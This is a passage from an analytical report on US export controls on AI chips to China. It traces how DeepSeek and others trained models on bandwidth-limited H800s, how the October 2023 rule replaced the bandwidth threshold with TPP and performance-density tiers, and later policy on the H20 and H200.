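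V3 is good evidence about the bandwidth threshold only if DeepSeek trained it on H800s. Allen pointed out that the company would have had a reason to hide any H100s, since nobody could legally sell them to China. It might also have been able to get some. Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but industry sources said that large H100 smuggling operations were under way by early 2024, and DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024.

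SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, said DeepSeek and High-Flyer had at least 10,000 H100s as well as 10,000 H800s. Some Chinese media reports claimed that DeepSeek used H100s for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. Nvidia, which had a stake in whether a customer had smuggled its products, disagreed. According to Asia Times, Nvidia said a company review indicated that DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired" H800s, not H100s.

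In January 2026, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) quoted a sentence from internal Nvidia records that also gave 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours for V3. The same sentence appears word for word in the summary of DeepSeek's technical report, so Nvidia's staff probably copied it rather than confirming the figure independently. The committee also found that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently.

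The industry analyst Ben Thompson, whom CSIS cites, argued that DeepSeek probably had chips with limited interconnect bandwidth, because many of the techniques in its model are ideal for such chips. The A.X models weaken this argument, because their developers used similar techniques without a bandwidth cap. The reported GPU-hours support DeepSeek's account better. A model that uses 37 billion parameters per token and trains on 14.8 trillion tokens needs about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over the main run's 2.664 million GPU-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, or 35 per cent of peak. This efficiency is normal, so DeepSeek did not need a hidden stock of chips to train V3 in the time it reported.

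*Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published by Unemployment Labs in November 2026, describes a method that recovers traces of a model's random starting values from its published parameters and identifies which type of chip generated them. V3 matches Hopper, the generation that includes both the H100 and the H800. This rules out a newer generation, but it does not settle the dispute because the method cannot tell the H100 and H800 apart. DeepSeek probably did train V3 on H800s, as it reported, though it may have had H100s for other work.

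The evidence that DeepSeek used restricted chips is much stronger for its later models. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a report that the company was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper. A senior US official made a similar accusation in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). Unemployment Labs then found Blackwell fingerprints in both versions of DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, although its method cannot show where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them.

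### Other models trained on H800s

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, also disclosed that it had used H800s for Kimi K2 (July 2025) and Kimi K2.5 (January 2026). Unemployment Labs lists both disclosures, and its own tests matched both models to Hopper chips. Moonshot released K2.5 more than two years after unlicensed sales of the H800 ended, so the chips sold in 2023 remained useful for years.

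The Kimi K2 family is larger than V3, with about 1.1 trillion parameters, of which it uses 32 billion for each token. *Dion3* (2026) describes the family's training layout as groups of 256 chips, with 16 pipeline stages and 16-way expert parallelism within each stage. That accounts for all 256 chips (16 × 16) and leaves none for splitting layers by tensor parallelism, so Moonshot's solution was much the same as DeepSeek's.

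DeepSeek was not an exception, but the detailed evidence comes from two companies that both built mixture-of-experts models. A developer that split ordinary layers across eight chips would have lost more time, as in the worked example. Unemployment Labs also found Hopper fingerprints in recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and several other Chinese companies, but these fingerprints could have come from H800s, H100s or H200s. The fingerprint of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, released in July 2026, matched Blackwell.

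## Criticism of the threshold and its replacement in October 2023

Complaints that the bandwidth threshold did little began well before DeepSeek released V3. In May 2023 Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research in Shanghai, told Reuters that Chinese AI companies seemed to see the handicap as "relatively small and manageable". Industry experts at the time estimated a slowdown of 10 to 30 per cent, which also suggested that the threshold had a limited effect.

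BIS had also invited public comments on the October 2022 rule. It received 43 and published its replies, sorted into 78 topics, with the revised rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Six topics were listed under ECCN 3A090. Only one of them dealt with the transfer rate, and the commenter only asked BIS to explain how to calculate it. The argument that bandwidth was the wrong thing to measure mostly came later, from people who knew how the rule had turned out.

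### A threshold that was easy to design around

Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher made that argument in CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, more than a year after BIS dropped the threshold. They also wrote that BIS had failed to foresee how easily companies could get round it. They suggested that a manufacturer could understate a chip's interconnect speed, or sell a chip with a "configurable" speed that the buyer could raise later.

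Neither example describes what Nvidia did, since it lowered the A800's interconnect rate permanently. But the criticism still holds, because Nvidia had a China version of the A100 on sale within weeks of the rule, with little loss to itself or its customers.

Any numerical threshold gives manufacturers a reason to build a chip just below it, so it matters how much performance they have to give up to do so. The A800 gave up very little. In the worked example above, its forward pass took 6 per cent longer than the A100's.

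### Whether bandwidth was the wrong thing to measure

Harithas and Schumacher identified two oversights in the 2022 rule. BIS "overemphasized interconnect speed as a key chokepoint", and it underestimated how far developers could get by using large numbers of weaker chips. These points are in tension, because a developer who makes up for weak chips by using more of them has to move more data between chips, which makes the links more important. The second point also doesn't apply to the A800 and H800, which computed as fast as the A100 and H100 in 16-bit arithmetic.

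Some testimony suggests that the slower links were a serious handicap. Allen (2025), in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a US Senate subcommittee that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had said US restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power for the same results. Allen attributed this to training on H800s instead of H100s.

Bandwidth can't account for a fourfold penalty. The H800's NVLink ran at 44 per cent of the H100's rate, so even a job that only exchanged data over NVLink would have taken just 2.25 times as long. Real training also involves computing, which the H800 did at full speed. Liang's higher figure must include something else, such as less efficient training methods or poorer data.

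The evidence from training supports a narrower criticism than the one Harithas and Schumacher made. Bandwidth between chips does matter, but BIS limited it mainly inside the server and set the limit high enough that engineers could work around it.

### The case for a gradual control

The main defence of the 2022 rule is that officials wanted to degrade China's capability over time while avoiding immediate disruption. A chip industry executive, speaking anonymously about private discussions with regulators, told Reuters that they "had to draw the line somewhere". A sudden shock might have led Chinese companies to abandon American chips and put more effort into making their own.

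Allen gave a similar account in a late 2023 interview with The Wire China. Allen said the thresholds matched the best technology of early 2020 and were meant to hold chips sold to China at that level while chips elsewhere improved. Nvidia's remark that the rule required "an expanding gap" between its products for China and its other products fits this account.

The bandwidth gap did widen, from a third of the unrestricted chip's NVLink rate on the A800 to more than half on the H800, and it would have reached 78 per cent on a B200 capped at 400 gigabytes per second. But the test did not limit computing speed on chips with slow links, so the chips sold to China were never held to the 2020 level of performance. The H800 computed about three times as fast as the A100, which China could no longer buy.

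It's also doubtful that starting with a lenient rule kept Chinese buyers loyal. Allen told The Wire China that in 2019, three years before the rule, the Chinese memory maker YMTC had 800 people working full time to remove American technology from its supply chain. Allen thought the worst policy was to keep signalling that the US would hold China back while still selling it what it needed to become independent.

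Jensen Huang has argued instead that the controls themselves drove customers away. He said that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95 per cent to 50 per cent since the start of the Biden administration (Vaid, 2025, *US export curbs on AI chips to China 'a failure'*). Most of that period came after the first rule or under much stricter ones, so the figure can't show what a gradual control would have done by itself.

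### The delay

Former officials told CSIS that by December 2022 it was clear inside the government that continued sales of the slower chips would defeat the policy. That was a month after the A800 became public and three months before the H800 did. BIS did not announce a new rule until 17 October 2023.

Consultation may explain part of the delay. BIS wrote in the revised rule that it had "engaged extensively" with its technical advisory committees, which include people from industry, to rework the limits in 3A090. But BIS could have restricted the A800 sooner by sending Nvidia another private letter, like the one it sent in August 2022.

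Officials may also have disagreed about the goal or changed their minds about it. Allen suggested to The Wire China that some people in the administration wanted China to miss the boom in large language models, and that ChatGPT had convinced others that they had less time than they had thought. Both suggestions are speculation, but either would explain why the limit seemed acceptable in October 2022 but not a year later.

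In its replies to commenters, BIS defended the quick start of the 2022 rule by saying that a six-month wait would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. By the same reasoning, the ten-month delay from December 2022 to October 2023 gave them time to stockpile A800s and H800s. According to Allen, Tencent said afterwards that it expected its stock of these chips to last for several years.

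### The October 2023 test

BIS said it made the change because it had learned that some uncontrolled chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. It cited public reporting, the intelligence agencies and comments on the rule, but did not name the A800 or H800 in that passage.

The new 3A090 has no bandwidth threshold. It uses total processing performance (TPP), which is still computing speed multiplied by bit length, but with clearer instructions for counting operations. The old limit of 4,800 remains, but reaching it is now enough by itself to require a licence.

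BIS added a second measure, performance density, to stop buyers from replacing one large controlled chip with several small uncontrolled ones. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's applicable die area in square millimetres. (The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, and the area counts only logic dies made with modern, non-planar transistors.) The test has two tiers:

- **3A090.a**, the upper tier, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.
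- **3A090.b**, the lower tier, covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

A chip with a third of the A100's circuits on a third of the area would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800. But its density would be the same as the A100's, about 6.0, so it would fall in the upper tier.

Exporters could still sell lower-tier data-centre chips to China without a full licence if they notified BIS first. BIS then had 25 days to review the sale and could refuse it. Military buyers were not eligible.

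BIS also needed a new way to avoid restricting ordinary consumer products, which the bandwidth threshold had excluded. It exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that were not "designed or marketed" for data centres, and let sellers of faster consumer chips use the notification procedure. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090 gaming card, with a TPP of about 5,280, was in the second group. Wccftech's *US Government Restricts Exports of NVIDIA’s China-Exclusive H800 & A800 AI GPUs* reproduces a filing in which Nvidia listed the card among the products affected.

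The table shows the test's results for four chips, using the server version of a chip where its versions differ. Nvidia made the last one, the H20, for China after the new rule.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | NVLink (GB/s) | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | 300 | Neither |
| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | Upper |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 814 | about 19 | 400 | Upper |
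| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | Neither |

One reply in the document contradicts the new test. BIS told the commenter who had asked about the "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090", but the revised entry doesn't contain it. BIS may have written the reply for an earlier draft, or confused 3A090 with the lower-level entry 3A991.p, which kept its limit of 150 gigabytes per second. The document has other slips, such as a reference to a Note 4 to 3A090 when the entry has only three notes. Exporters have to follow the text of the entry, so the bandwidth threshold in 3A090 no longer applied.

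The rule was due to take effect on 17 November 2023, but Nvidia had to stop selling the A800 and H800 in China earlier. According to BTW Media's *US imposes swift chip export restrictions, impacting Nvidia’s Chinese market*, the government made the restrictions on Nvidia's chips effective immediately on 23 October. Nvidia disclosed this the next day. Fortune (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had already completed its 2023 Chinese orders and had been trying to deliver some of its 2024 orders before the November deadline.

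### The H20

At the Reagan National Defense Forum on 2 December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip companies against repeating what Nvidia had done. She said that if they redesigned a chip around a particular "cut line" and it enabled China to do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

Nvidia had already planned such a chip. The H20 performs 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, 1.3 per cent below the lower tier's threshold of 2,400. The tier's other condition starts at a TPP of 1,600 but requires a density of at least 3.2. The H20's density is lower than that because Nvidia built it on the same large die as the H100 and left much of the computing power unused. If the die had been smaller than 740 square millimetres, a chip with the same TPP would have needed a licence or a notification. In late 2023, Allen described the H20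 as a chip in the "gray zone" that BIS could review, but by these figures it was just outside.

The new rule no longer limited interconnect bandwidth, so Nvidia gave the H20 the H100's full NVLink bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second. This did little for training, because the H20 computes so slowly that it seldom waits for data. In the previous section's example, the H20 would take about 11.1 milliseconds to compute its share of the layer and 0.52 to exchange results. The total of 11.7 milliseconds is about four times the H800's 2.8, even though the H800 has less than half the bandwidth.

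Nvidia therefore had to give up much more performance to meet the new test than it had to meet the old one. The new test also brought the legal limit on computing speed close to the V100's speed, which officials had expected the 2022 rule to do. The H20's TPP is only 18 per cent higher than the V100's.

The H20 was much better than the V100 at running models, however. That work often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it computes, and the H20 has 96 gigabytes of very fast memory. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that the H20 was 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running models. By then China had roughly a million H20s, and Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million more. Raimondo left office in January 2025 without stopping the sales.

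### Whether better software defeats any threshold

A broader objection is that no limit on hardware can work for long because software keeps improving. Gupta, Walker and Reddie make this argument in *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), using the example of Hunyuan-Large, a model that Tencent released in November 2024 and said it had trained on H20s. They found well-known methods for saving memory and computation in Tencent's published training code, including 16-bit arithmetic, a mixture-of-experts design, and spreading the model's parameters, gradients and running averages across many chips. The code also set up direct transfers between chips over InfiniBand, with eight chips in each server.

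This shows that a Chinese company could train a competitive model on chips that were legal under the October 2023 rule, but not that the rule had no effect. American developers can use the same methods on faster chips, so better software reduces the cost of training for both sides without removing the American advantage in hardware. Gupta and colleagues also understate that advantage by crediting the H20 with three-quarters of the H100's performance. The H20's TPP is only 15 per cent of the H100's, so a developer would need more than six H20s to match the computing speed of one H100.

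The argument is stronger against the bandwidth threshold than against a limit on computing performance, because engineers can work around slow links, as DeepSeek did, but it is harder to make up for less computing performance. Developers can find more efficient models, but each model still takes a certain number of operations to train.

Gupta and colleagues also describe a case in which software removed a communication limit completely. Nvidia's drivers prevent RTX 4090 cards from exchanging data directly, although the hardware supports it. In June 2024 Tiny Corp., an American start-up, published modified drivers that restored the feature. Nvidia imposed the restriction for its own reasons, but the case shows why the 2022 rule needed to cover chips that were "programmable to have" a higher rate.

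### Bandwidth in later controls

Interconnect bandwidth returned as a criterion in April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government's stated concern was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. IFP had just argued that Chinese orders for the H20 probably breached the existing supercomputer rule, because a cluster of about 2,700 chips would reach that rule's limit.

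As Nvidia described it, this requirement set no minimum computing speed, unlike the 2022 test. The government issued it privately to one company and did not change 3A090 itself. The government later agreed to license the H20 but had approved only limited quantities by December 2025, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

By this time the debate had largely moved from links between chips to the link between a chip and its memory, which the 2022 test had deliberately left out. In December 2024 BIS restricted sales to China of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips. In 2025 IFP proposed that BIS also limit the memory bandwidth of the chips themselves, alongside TPP and performance density.

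On 13 January 2026, BIS loosened the controls by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth. The H200 matches the H100's computing speed and full NVLink rate of 900 gigabytes per second, so BIS was now willing to license a chip that exceeded both 2022 thresholds.

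The conditions mostly concern quantities and customers. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, report that total shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to US users, and that sellers must identify anyone who will use the chips remotely. The October 2023 test still determined which chips needed a licence, and the January policy changed only how BIS judged applications.

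### A much tighter limit on links

Some researchers still think that limiting bandwidth could stop large training runs, if the limit were far stricter and applied to different links. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered how countries could check that a data centre was not training a large model. One of their proposals is to let a group of chips, for example 128, communicate quickly with each other but very slowly with everything outside the group. The outside connection would be fast enough for the text going into and out of a finished model, but too slow for the gradients that groups must exchange to train one together.

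As a rough calculation, suppose several groups of 128 H100s train a model with 70 billion parameters, and each group processes a million tokens per step. At half their peak speed, the chips in a group need about 6.6 seconds for the computing. Each group then has to send about 280 gigabytes to combine its gradients with the others'. To make the step 100 times longer, this exchange would have to take about 11 minutes, so the connection would have to be limited to about 0.4 gigabytes per second for the whole group.

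With the InfiniBand adapters in DeepSeek's servers, 128 chips could together send 6,400 gigabytes per second. The limit would cut the bandwidth between groups by a factor of about 15,000, whereas Nvidia cut the H800's NVLink bandwidth by a factor of 2.25 and left InfiniBand unchanged. The limit would hardly affect running a model, because even a group handling a million tokens per second at four bytes each would use only 1 per cent of the permitted bandwidth.

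Developers could reduce the penalty by compressing the gradients or exchanging them less often, and Scher and Thiergart list progress in this kind of distributed training as one of the main difficulties for verification. A patient developer could also train within one group. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, 128 H800s would have finished the main training run in about 2.4 years. The proposal also depends on inspectors being able to enter the data centre and check that nobody has added faster connections. An export rule does not provide that access once the chips have reached the buyer.
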